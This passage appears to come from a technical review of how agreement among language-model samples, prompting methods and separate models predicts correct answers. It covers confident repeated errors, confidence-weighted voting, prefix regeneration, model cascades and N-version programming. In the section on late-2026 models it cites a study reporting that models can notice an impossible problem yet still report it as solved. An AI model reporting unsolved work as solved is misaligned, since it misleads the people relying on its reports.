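Ding's study is also limited because the runners wrote their own prompts and did not record which versions of the models they used. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions, using dated model versions and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 reached a vote share of 80% on 81% of questions and mini on 63%, while both were right 48% of the time. The differences in prompts are also less of a problem than they might seem, because on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who tried them.

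None of the models in the main study was trained in long reasoning. A smaller check took ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions from three Claude models that reason before answering. When the vote share was at least 80%, the majority answer was wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus reached that vote share on 88% of questions, but its majority answers were right slightly less often overall than Sonnet's (58% against 63%).

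### Saving samples and passing on hard questions

Vote share can help decide when to stop sampling even if it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Ding simulated a rule that stopped drawing samples once they agreed. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, or 60% fewer, and the majority answer was wrong just as often, on 60.3% of questions. Stopping early gives the same result as long as early agreement predicts which answer would win the full vote, whether or not that answer is right.

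Ding simulated a cascade on GPQA that passed questions with a low vote share to another model. At best, it answered 36% correctly, compared with 34% when it passed on questions at random. GPT-4.1 mini alone scored 40%. The cascade sent the questions with the most disagreement to GPT-4.1, which scored only 33% when it answered every question. Vote share had some success in picking out harder questions, but a cascade also needs a second model that does better on them.

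### Wrong answers that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that pass even a unanimity rule. They call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all mean the same thing. They counted these errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total.

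Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting errors. They scored each by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
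| How much the samples differ in meaning | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own judgement of whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations as it reads the answer | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Vote share, in the first row, cannot score above 0.5 on these errors because a wrong answer with a vote share of 100% can at best tie with a right one. The other detectors use information besides agreement and do better, but all of them lose accuracy.

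The second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B made the same self-consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. Llama-3.1-70B is also much larger, so some of that difference probably comes from its greater knowledge.

Newer models also make self-consistent errors. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples repeated the original answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine confirmed errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Asking the model to state its confidence along with the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.94 against 0.79 for Sonnet. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, and three extra samples allow only four levels of agreement.

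When the vote is unanimous, a system needs evidence from outside the vote. Wang, Wang and Yang had the model search for documents that supported a different answer, then answer again with those documents in view. Wrong unanimous answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%. They combined this with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another. On MedQA, the combined rule accepted about 55% of unanimous answers, and 9.0% of those it accepted were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous answers. By those figures, it rejected roughly 36 right answers and 8 wrong ones for every 100 unanimous votes. That might suit a clinic with a doctor free to review the rejected answers, but it is a lot of right answers to reject when the rule removes fewer than two-thirds of the errors.

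### How reasoning concentrates errors

Tan and colleagues left the cause of self-consistent errors open. Althoubi looked at one possible influence, long reasoning, by measuring how often a model's wrong answers match. For a problem on which $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This index is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, with four answering 12 and two answering 15. The index is then $(4\cdot3 + 2\cdot1)/(6\cdot5)$, or about 0.47. It would be 0 if all six answers differed and 1 if they all matched.

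As the previous section described, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons when the Qwen3 models had reasoning switched on. The median rise in the index was 0.13. Some of that rise could have come from problem difficulty, because a model makes fewer errors when it reasons and the remaining errors are on harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems.

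On open-ended problems, reasoning reduced the variety of answers. The smaller model gave 522 distinct answers across MATH-500 with reasoning off and 339 with it on. GPQA Diamond has only four options per question, but with reasoning on, wrong answers were more likely to be the same option, and the index rose from 0.65 to 0.77.

Reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which those matching errors could make the vote wrong. Problems on which fewer than half the samples were right became 2.7 times less common on average. The reduction was about sixfold on one set of competition mathematics but only 1.4-fold on GPQA Diamond, so hard science questions remain difficult for voting.

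The vote share also became slightly less informative when reasoning was turned on. For the smaller model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four benchmarks together. The larger model showed the same pattern. Results for individual benchmarks were mixed, and Althoubi does not claim that the difference holds between separate models.

Guessing puts a further limit on any confidence signal in a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $K$ of questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)c$, so $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$. The best possible signal ranks everything the model knows above its errors, but it cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Its AUROC is therefore at most

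$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

Google's Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, which implies that it got about 18% right without guessing and that more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The limit is therefore 0.74. Agreement scored 0.61, which is weak, but less weak than it would be if the limit were 1.

### Weighting votes by confidence

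If a wrong answer has more samples behind it, a natural repair is to give more weight to the samples in which the model was more confident. Each sample $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the vote returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Suppose three samples give the answer 40 with a confidence of 0.5 each, and two give 25 with a confidence of 0.9 each. A plain vote returns 40 by three to two, but a vote weighted by confidence returns 25 by 1.8 to 1.5.

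Althoubi tried seven versions of this, using signals such as token probability, reasoning length and the number of hedging words. Testing each version on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 combinations. None beat plain voting by a statistically significant margin after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five did, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

That null result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because weighted and plain voting differed on only 1.5% of decisions, an average of 3.6 problems per combination. A standard two-sided test needs at least six differences, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% level, so in a typical combination weighting could not have shown a significant gain even if every change had been correct. The more useful finding is that the weights seldom changed the winner. When they did, the weighted answer was right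 56.3% of the time. If plain voting was right in all the other cases where the two differed, weighting raised overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

A confidence score can rank answers well and still change nothing. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, sets out the arithmetic for a system that replaces answers it doubts. Among the answers it replaces, let $e$ be the fraction that were wrong, $r$ the chance that a replacement corrects a wrong answer, and $h$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The net gain per replaced answer is

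$$er - (1-e)h$$

Suppose half the doubted answers are wrong, and replacing them all corrects 20% of the wrong ones but spoils 10% of the right ones. The system then gains five right answers for every 100 it replaces. If the replacements are never right, even a perfect detector of wrong answers gains nothing. In one of Sethi's tests with a small model, a score reached an AUROC of 0.99, but every outcome was the same as with a single sample, despite using more than four times as many model calls.

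Weighted voting compares only samples for the same question, so a signal with a high AUROC may still be useless for it. The AUROC may be high because the signal separates easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question. Bahuguna found this weakness in the odds at the answer token. Higher confidence can even count against an answer. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals, a higher probability of the answer tokens counted in favour of an answer for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, but against it with reasoning on. The larger Qwen3 model did not show this reversal.

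Other studies do report gains from weighting votes by confidence. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* weighted each sample by the model's assessment of its own answer. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), that method matched or beat plain voting with fewer samples. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a model to give better confidence scores and used them as weights on trivia questions. With 16 samples per question, weighted voting was 79.05% accurate, compared with 78.59% for plain voting and 74.69% for a single sample. At least one of the 16 samples was right on 87.19% of questions, so the weights recovered only a small part of what plain voting missed.

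A system can also discard its least confident samples before the vote, which Althoubi did not test. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) did this and weighted the remaining votes by confidence, in one setting keeping only the most confident 10% of samples. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested such methods with 128 samples per question. The results hardly differed from those of a plain vote except when 90% of the samples were discarded, and that setting worked less well than in the original study. The original study started with 512 samples, so about 51 were left to vote instead of 13. Discarding may therefore help only when a system can generate hundreds of samples.

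### Regenerating the end of an answer

The signals above come from samples that already exist. Prefix consistency, a method that Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, runs part of each sample again:

1. Draw a sample and note its answer.
2. Keep the first 75% of its tokens and discard the rest.
3. Have the model continue from that point and note the new answer.
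4. If the two answers match, give that answer a full vote. If they differ, give each one a smaller vote of a half, a quarter or an eighth, depending on the version.
5. Add up the votes from all samples.

The method relies on right answers recurring more often than wrong ones. Right answers recurred more often in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four science and mathematics tests. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of science problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B repeated right answers 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. The gap was much smaller for a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the same test, at 45% and 38%.

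With only two possible answers it is easy to see how this can rescue a minority. Suppose each sample is right with probability $p$, right answers come back with probability $r_C$ and wrong ones with probability $r_W$. When the two attempts differ, both answers get the same small vote and the difference between them does not change. The right answer therefore wins, given enough samples, if

$$p\,r_C > (1-p)\,r_W$$

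If 66% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones come back, the right answer wins whenever $p$ is above about 25%. For example, if 30 of 100 samples are right, about 20 of them come back, compared with about 16 of the 70 wrong ones. For the Nemotron model, the right answer needs about 45% of samples, which is little better than the 50% needed in plain voting. The averages also overstate how well the method works on the hardest problems, where right answers come back less often but wrong answers come back at nearly the same rate.

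Iwase and colleagues report that prefix consistency reached the accuracy of a very large plain vote with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer. Their target was 99% of the gain that plain voting can achieve, and plain voting uses most of its tokens on the last few percent. With GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, plain voting needed about 45,000 tokens per problem for 75% of the gain, 107,000 for 90% and 2.5 million for 99%. Prefix consistency used about a twentieth as many tokens at the 99% target but only about half as many at 90%. Savings should be closer to half for a system that would have stopped at a few dozen samples anyway.

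Prefix consistency raised accuracy in some cases. On AIME 2025, plain voting with Ministral3-14B levelled off at 57.6%, while a version of prefix consistency reached about 62%. It gave little or no benefit on the same test with Nemotron3-30B, whose single answers were already right 90% of the time.

These gains are compatible with Althoubi's null result. Prefix consistency uses extra computation to gather new evidence about each sample, and the regenerated answers also count as votes, so it can find an answer that none of the original samples gave. Iwase and colleagues drew up to 128 samples per problem, while Althoubi had eight. Much of their gain is also a saving in tokens, which a comparison at a fixed eight samples would not show. Their results for ordinary confidence signals resemble Althoubi's. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, those signals were often close to chance at separating right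 samples from wrong ones for the same problem, and for Ministral3-14B several were well below chance.

Regeneration can't correct an error that the model repeats from the same starting point. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 62% of its wrong answers. The method also needs reasoning text that a system can cut and continue, but many commercial services hide that text or show only a summary.

### The models of late 2026

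No published audit of vote share appears to cover the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It ran several of these models three times on each of 25 solvable engineering problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time. GPT-6 Sol solved 16 every time, eight in only some runs, and one in none. Intermittent failures like those eight should lower the vote share and so be detectable, unlike the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues found. Three runs per problem are too few to say how often a model fails consistently.

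Strong models are also hard to audit because they make few mistakes on familiar tests. Sethi tried several checking methods on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 60 school mathematics problems, and the methods that could replace a doubtful answer never did. In a further set of samples, only four wrong answers were available to correct. A statistically significant result needed six corrections, so even a perfect check could not have reached that threshold. An audit of a current model therefore needs questions on which the model still makes dozens of errors.

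## Accepting an answer only when two prompting methods agree

Samples drawn from one prompt can all repeat an error that a different prompt would avoid. A system can therefore get a second opinion from the same model by changing how it asks. The usual pairing is chain-of-thought with program-of-thought, and the simplest rule takes two calls:

1. Ask for a chain-of-thought answer.
2. Ask for a program-of-thought answer and run the program.
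3. If the two final answers match, accept them.
4. If they differ, or the program crashes, abstain.

Step 3 needs some tolerance for rounding, since a program may print 33.333333 where the prose has 33.33.

Imani, Du and Shrivastava described an early system of this kind, MathPrompter, in 2023. It first replaced the numbers in a problem with letters, so the bakery problem would become one about A trays of B rolls, with C rolls sold to each of D customers. The model then wrote an algebraic expression for the answer, such as (AB − CD) × 3/4, and separately a Python function. The system tested both on the same sets of random numbers and used the real numbers only if the results matched every time. It repeated this about five times and returned the most frequent answer.

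The random numbers guard against coincidence. A solution that wrongly adds 2 and 2 gets the same result as one that correctly multiplies them, but with 3 and 7 the results differ. On MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, Imani and colleagues reported 92.5% accuracy with a 175-billion-parameter GPT model, compared with 78.7% for chain-of-thought prompting. Agreement can't explain the whole gain, because MathPrompter also voted over repeated runs and had a computer do the arithmetic in both versions.

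### Coverage and accuracy when errors overlap

The rule accepts an answer in two situations: both methods are right, or both give the same wrong answer. So

$$\text{selective accuracy} = \frac{P(\text{both right})}{P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{same wrong answer})}$$

and the denominator is the coverage. Let the two methods be right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, let $w$ be the chance that both are wrong, and let $m$ be the share of those joint errors on which the wrong answers match. At least one method is right with probability $1-w$, and $a+b$ counts the cases where both are right twice, so

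$$P(\text{both right}) = a + b - 1 + w, \qquad P(\text{same wrong answer}) = mw$$

If one method is right 85% of the time, another is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of questions. The second column of figures is for methods with the same accuracies whose errors overlap more.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods wrong | 3% | 10% |
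| Share of joint errors that match | 30% | 60% |
| Both methods right | 68% | 75% |
| Same wrong answer | 0.9% | 6% |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 81% |
| Selective accuracy | 98.7% | 92.6% |

The overlap corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.5. As in the earlier yes/no calculation, it raises coverage but lowers accuracy. The system accepts answers to 12 more questions in every 100, but it also accepts more than six times as many wrong answers. When $w$ rises by one percentage point, coverage rises by $1+m$ points, of which $m$ are false acceptances.

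Either change alone would lower selective accuracy less than both together. Selective accuracy would be 97.4% if only the matching share rose to 60%, and 96.2% if only the joint errors rose to 10%.

Both matching shares are plausible. Althoubi's collision index, the chance that two wrong samples match, averaged 0.10 to 0.59 on open-ended mathematics and 0.59 to 0.77 on multiple-choice tests. Two different methods should match less often than two samples from the same prompt, so 60% is pessimistic for mathematics, though it may be about right for multiple choice.

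### Checking GPT-3.5 before paying for GPT-4

The main experiment on this rule comes from Yue, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*. They built a cascade from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a time when GPT-4 cost 30 times as much per output token. GPT-3.5 generated up to 20 samples per question, split between chain-of-thought and program-of-thought prompting. If the majority answers from the two methods matched, the system accepted that answer. Otherwise, GPT-4 answered by a vote over three samples.

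With coverage $c$, the average cost per question is roughly

$$C_{\text{weak}} + (1-c)\,C_{\text{strong}}$$

GPT-3.5's samples cost about 12% as much as GPT-4's, so the cascade saves money once it accepts GPT-3.5's answers to more than about 12% of questions. The table gives averages over six datasets covering word problems, tables, calendar dates, walking directions, and the effects of steps in a procedure.

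| System | Accuracy | Cost relative to always using GPT-4 with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 only, chain-of-thought vote | 82.1% | 12% |
| Cascade: two sets of program-of-thought examples must agree | 89.4% | 32% |
| Cascade: two sets of chain-of-thought examples must agree | 90.5% | 31% |
| Cascade: chain-of-thought and program-of-thought must agree | 92.5% | 40% |
| GPT-4 only, one chain-of-thought answer | 92.6% | 74% |
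| GPT-4 only, chain-of-thought vote over three | 93.1% | 100% |

Yue and colleagues also tried pooling the samples from both methods and accepting the most frequent answer if its vote share passed a threshold. Their headline result for this mixed cascade was an accuracy of about 0.929, against 0.931 for GPT-4 with a vote, at 40% of the cost. (The detailed figures are 0.927 at 39% and 0.929 at 43%.) Using GPT-4 with a vote as the baseline makes the savings look larger, because a single GPT-4 answer was cheaper and nearly as accurate. Compared with a single answer, the mixed cascade saved about 46% of the cost instead of 60%.

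The mixed cascade in the table also sent more questions to GPT-4 than the other cascades did, which would raise its accuracy however good the check was. The pooled version allows a fairer comparison. With two sets of chain-of-thought examples, even requiring all the answers to agree gave only 92.4% accuracy, at 57% of GPT-4's cost. Mixing the methods gave 92.7% at 39%. The exception was the date-question dataset, where two sets of program examples did just as well as the mixture.

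One problem from the paper shows why a second set of chain-of-thought examples adds less than a second method. A furniture shop asks for $1,350 in advance and six instalments of $350, a total of $3,450. A rival's offer totals $3,350. With both sets of examples, GPT-3.5 wrongly calculated the first total as $3,150 and gave the difference as $200. The program gave the correct difference, $100.

When chain-of-thought gave a wrong answer and program-of-thought gave a different one, the program's answer was right 43% of the time and also wrong 57% of the time. The check rejects the chain-of-thought answer in both cases.

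For three of the datasets, Yue and colleagues reported how many answers passed the pooled rule and how many of those were right. They also replaced GPT-3.5 with a much weaker model, Llama-2-13B. CREPE is the dataset about steps in a procedure.

| Model and dataset | Coverage, 60% threshold | Selective accuracy | Coverage, 80% threshold | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 77% | 96.4% | 64% | 98.5% |
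| GPT-3.5, dates | 72% | 88.7% | 59% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CREPE | 72% | 91.6% | 59% | 95.6% |
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 16% | 92.3% | 7% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B, dates | 46% | 82.4% | 20% | 93.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, CREPE | 24% | 63.9% | 1% | 60.0% |

On date questions, raising GPT-3.5's threshold lowered coverage by 13 points and raised accuracy by just over one point. Most of the remaining errors had strong support from both methods. On GSM8K, Llama-2-13B's answers to the same question seldom agreed, so the cascade would send nearly everything to GPT-4. On CREPE, more than a third of the answers that did agree were wrong.

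Doubling the samples to 40 raised the cost without helping the system tell easy questions from hard ones.

### Agreement in newer models

Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, repeated the pairing on five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used 500 questions from each of five datasets, mostly covering school mathematics, finance and tables. The system alternated between the two methods for up to 40 samples in total and stopped as soon as any chain-of-thought answer matched any program's answer. It could also stop if one answer had a large enough lead over the rest.

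The first two answers matched on 78.6% of questions. The system needed 4.3 samples on average and reached 85.4% accuracy, while a vote over 40 chain-of-thought samples used 9.3 times as many and reached 84.6%. Running a program added less than half a second. Stopping when the first two answers from the *same* method matched gave lower accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 stopped after two samples more often than GPT-3.5 did.

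These results are stronger evidence for using agreement to save samples than for trusting the agreed answer. Saparkhan and colleagues report that 99.1% to 99.9% of agreements were "safe", but "safe" here means that the answer was correct *or* that the full set of samples would have been wrong too. A misreading repeated in all 40 samples therefore counts as safe. This definition suits a stopping rule, but not a user who needs the answer to be correct.

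The formula above gives some idea of the missing figure. Single answers were right 81.4% of the time with chain-of-thought and 78.5% with program-of-thought. The two methods matched on 78.6% of questions, so $w(1+m)$ must be 18.7%, which means both were wrong on between 9% and 19% of questions. If their errors were independent within each dataset, both would have been wrong on about 6%. Saparkhan and colleagues describe the correlation between the methods' errors as very low, but their averages suggest a good deal of overlap. Selective accuracy after two samples would be about 94.5% if 30% of the joint errors matched, and about 91% if 60% matched.

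The pairing also needs a model that is good at both methods. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters solved 35.6% of competition problems with chain-of-thought but only 19.2% with programs. After extra training on each method, it scored 49.8% when it stopped at the first match between methods, compared with 51.4% for an ordinary chain-of-thought vote.

All five main models date from 2025 or earlier. It is not yet known whether the errors of late-2026 models overlap more or less, but there are reasons to expect more overlap.

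### What running the code adds

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of writing code from that of running it by adding a version in which the model writes a program and then traces its steps without running it. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, such as long arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks.

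| What the model writes | What works out the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The model | 17.2% |
| A program | The model, tracing it step by step | 17.4% |
| The same program | Python | 48.8% |

Writing code made no measurable difference to accuracy, but running the code nearly tripled it. A cross-check depends on the two methods making different errors, which they can do even when their accuracy is equal. The study's significance test implies that exactly one of the prose answer and the traced program was right on only about 6% of runs, compared with 35% for the traced and executed programs. On these tasks, then, most of the difference between the methods comes from the interpreter.

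In *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023) compared chain-of-thought with writing programs on GSM8K and on a version of it with very large numbers. The larger numbers cut the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 66% to 24% with chain-of-thought, but only from 76% to 71% with programs. They also found that ten programs for one question usually resembled each other more than ten prose solutions did, so extra programs may add little variety.

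Tong and colleagues' tasks leave almost nothing to interpret, which limits what they can show about word problems. In one of Yue and colleagues' cases, two brothers sell lemonade and make $25 in profit. Each gallon brings in $10 and costs $5 to make, so they sold five gallons. With both sets of chain-of-thought examples, GPT-3.5 treated the $25 as total sales and answered two and a half gallons. The program it wrote subtracted the costs first and got the correct answer of five. The program was right because it started from a better reading of the problem, not because an interpreter ran it. It is unclear how often this happens.

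If the pairing mostly catches calculation slips, it should catch less as models get better at arithmetic, since more of the remaining errors will be misreadings. Many current models can also run code while reasoning, so their chain-of-thought answer may rest on the same kind of program as the second answer. Agreement between the two would then be weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

Requiring agreement rejects many correct answers when one method is far weaker than the other. Prose answers were right on only 17.2% of Tong and colleagues' runs, so both methods could be right on at most 17.2%. The rule would have rejected at least about two-thirds of the program's correct answers.

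### One misreading, two matching answers

When Saparkhan and colleagues looked at wrong answers on which the methods agreed, they found the same misinterpretation behind both. In some, the model took the year a business breaks even as its first profitable year. In others, it treated a recurring pay rise as a single one. A problem of that last kind might go:

> Dana starts a job at $40,000 a year and gets a $2,000 raise every year. How much does Dana earn in total over the first three years?

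The salaries are $40,000, $42,000 and $44,000, which add up to $126,000. Suppose the model assumes just one raise. Its prose answer says that Dana earns $40,000 in the first year and $42,000 in each of the next two, for a total of $124,000. Its program is:

```python
start = 40000
after_raise = start + 2000
total = start + 2 * after_raise
print(total)
```

Python prints 124000, so the two methods agree on a wrong answer and the system accepts it, as it would with the misread bakery problem. Testing with random numbers, as MathPrompter does, would not catch the error. If the starting salary is $S$ and the raise is $R$, both solutions compute $3S + 2R$ instead of the correct $3S + 3R$, so they match for any values.

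Code can also run without crashing while it models the wrong thing. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) made small changes, such as flipping a sign, to programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids. The programs still ran, but their physics was wrong.

### When the methods disagree

When the two methods disagree, at least one answer is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. If a stronger model is available, it is safer to send it the question alone than to include the two answers. Yue and colleagues tried including them for the questions their cascade had rejected, telling GPT-4 that the answer might be close to GPT-3.5's two answers but that these hints could be wrong. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 86.7% on GSM8K and from 77.4% to 72.7% on CREPE. It rose only on date questions, from 89.2% to 91.0%. GPT-4 tended to follow the hints, particularly when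 both were wrong.

Without a stronger model, the system has to settle the conflict some other way, and models are not good at settling it themselves. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models that run Python while reasoning. They used another model to review more than 32,000 solutions and found that the reasoning conflicted with the program's output in 40% to 60% of the solutions with wrong answers. The model under study kept its own conclusion in more than half of the conflicts.

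Sometimes the program was right but the model's final answer was wrong. One problem asks for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The program returned 17, which is correct, but the model answered 18, the result it had reached by reasoning. Cases like this made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four datasets.

Always believing the program would be a mistake too, since the model may have written the wrong one. Xu and colleagues let the model's confidence in its code decide. Their score is the geometric mean, over the $n$ tokens of the program, of the highest probability the model gave any token at that point:

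$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

If $C$ reaches a threshold, the system tells the model to accept the program's output and give its answer. If $C$ is lower, it tells the model to use the output to rethink both its reasoning and its code. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. Token use fell by 5% to 11% in the four models whose resource use was measured.

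For some models, a single benchmark accounts for much of those averages. SimpleTIR-7B gained 16.6 points on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, and between 1.1 and 3.3 on each of the other four. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Still, the results suggest that some right answers can be recovered when answers conflict, and that a model without this method discards many of them.

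Berman and colleagues found a similar bias against numerical output. They gave eight open models four descriptions of one physical system: a program, its equations, an account in words and a table of results. They sometimes corrupted one of the four, then asked the models whether all four agreed and, if not, which was the odd one out. The models reported a conflict 63% of the time when the program was corrupted, but also 47% of the time when all four agreed. In 21% of the cases with a corrupted program, they wrongly picked the table of results. It is therefore better to compare the final answers of two solutions using ordinary software than to ask a model whether the solutions agree.

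A system with only one model can also keep sampling until the two methods agree, as Saparkhan and colleagues' system did. This improves the final answer on average. But the questions that need more sampling are harder, and a match on the tenth attempt deserves less trust than a match on the first because more attempts give wrong answers more chances to coincide.

### Asking a question whole and in parts

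Programs are little help with a question such as "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", which calls for a chain of facts. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, compare two other routes to an answer. The model answers the whole question directly. It also answers a first part, such as who was President when the war ended, and then a second part with the first answer filled in: who was that person's wife? If the two final answers differ, the model has contradicted itself. (An operad is a mathematical structure for operations that plug into one another, as these questions do.)

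Suppose a model is asked who was First Lady when the Second World War ended. It answers "Eleanor Roosevelt" directly, but when the question is split into parts, it names Harry Truman as President and then Bess Truman as his wife. The disagreement exposes the error in the direct answer, since Truman had become President a few months before the war ended. The check can still miss errors that affect both methods. A model that wrongly dates the end of the war to 1944 may answer "Eleanor Roosevelt" both times. The check may also reject a correct direct answer if the first part asks only for the year, because two Presidents served in 1945.

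Bottman and colleagues tested twelve models without long reasoning on four datasets of multi-step questions, using human-written divisions of each question into two parts. The check takes three calls per question. Adding its score to agreement among three chain-of-thought samples raised selective accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, by 0.086 to 0.096 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the dataset, compared with that agreement alone. It also raised AUROC by 0.092 to 0.164.

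They present this as a comparison at equal compute, but the combined score uses six calls, three for the samples and three for the new check, against three for the score it is compared with. Some of the gain could come from the extra calls. The gains over agreement among ten samples were smaller but still positive on every dataset. The check measures more than how much the answer in parts varies, because drawing that answer ten times and scoring the agreement did not reproduce the signal.

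For five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.6, another model extracted the first sub-question from each model's reasoning, so nobody had to break the questions down by hand. The gains in average selective accuracy shrank to between 0.017 and 0.042. Agreement among three samples predicted correctness better than agreement between the two methods did. The correlation between the two signals was only 0.39, however, and using both predicted correctness better than using either alone.

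The rate of agreement between the two methods can also help estimate a model's accuracy, which coverage alone does not reveal. Across the twelve models, those with higher agreement tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 on the four datasets. Bottman and colleagues fitted a line to eleven models and used it to predict the twelfth's accuracy from its rate of agreement. The predictions were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.6 for predictions based on agreement among ten samples. An operator would need an answer key to fit the line on other models, but could then estimate a new model's accuracy without one.

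## Comparing answers from different models

Two prompting methods still rely on one model's knowledge, so a gap in that knowledge can spoil both answers. A separately trained model may not have the same gap. A system can compare models as follows:

1. Send the question to several models, preferably from different developers, without letting any of them see another's work.
2. Extract and group the final answers, as in majority voting.
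3. Accept the common answer if enough models gave it. A strict rule requires all of them, and a looser one requires a majority.
4. If the answers split, abstain or ask further models.

Each model solves the question from scratch. None of them grades another's solution, which would be a learned checker.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming, which dates from 1978, applies this idea to software. Separate programmers write N programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

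Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and each version then ran on a million tests. Individually, the versions were extremely reliable. But more than one version failed on the same test substantially more often than would be expected if failures were independent, so they rejected the assumption. They concluded that engineers should use multiversion programming with care and include dependent errors in any estimate of its reliability.

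Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers described it as a test of one aspect of the method, whether the versions' failures were statistically independent. Voting among versions could still be useful, but engineers could no longer calculate its reliability by multiplying failure rates.

N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026), language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to start experimenting again. Extra answers from language models are even cheaper, and their value also depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions.

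### Four models on seven benchmarks

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. In the main comparison, Qwen3-235B generated 12 candidate answers to each question. An ordinary vote picked the most frequent candidate, while the panel method picked the one that the largest number of other models had reached independently, using frequency only to break ties. The last column of the table shows the share of questions with at least one correct candidate, which is the highest accuracy any method of picking could reach.

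| Benchmark | Questions | Vote within one model | Choice by the panel | At least one candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
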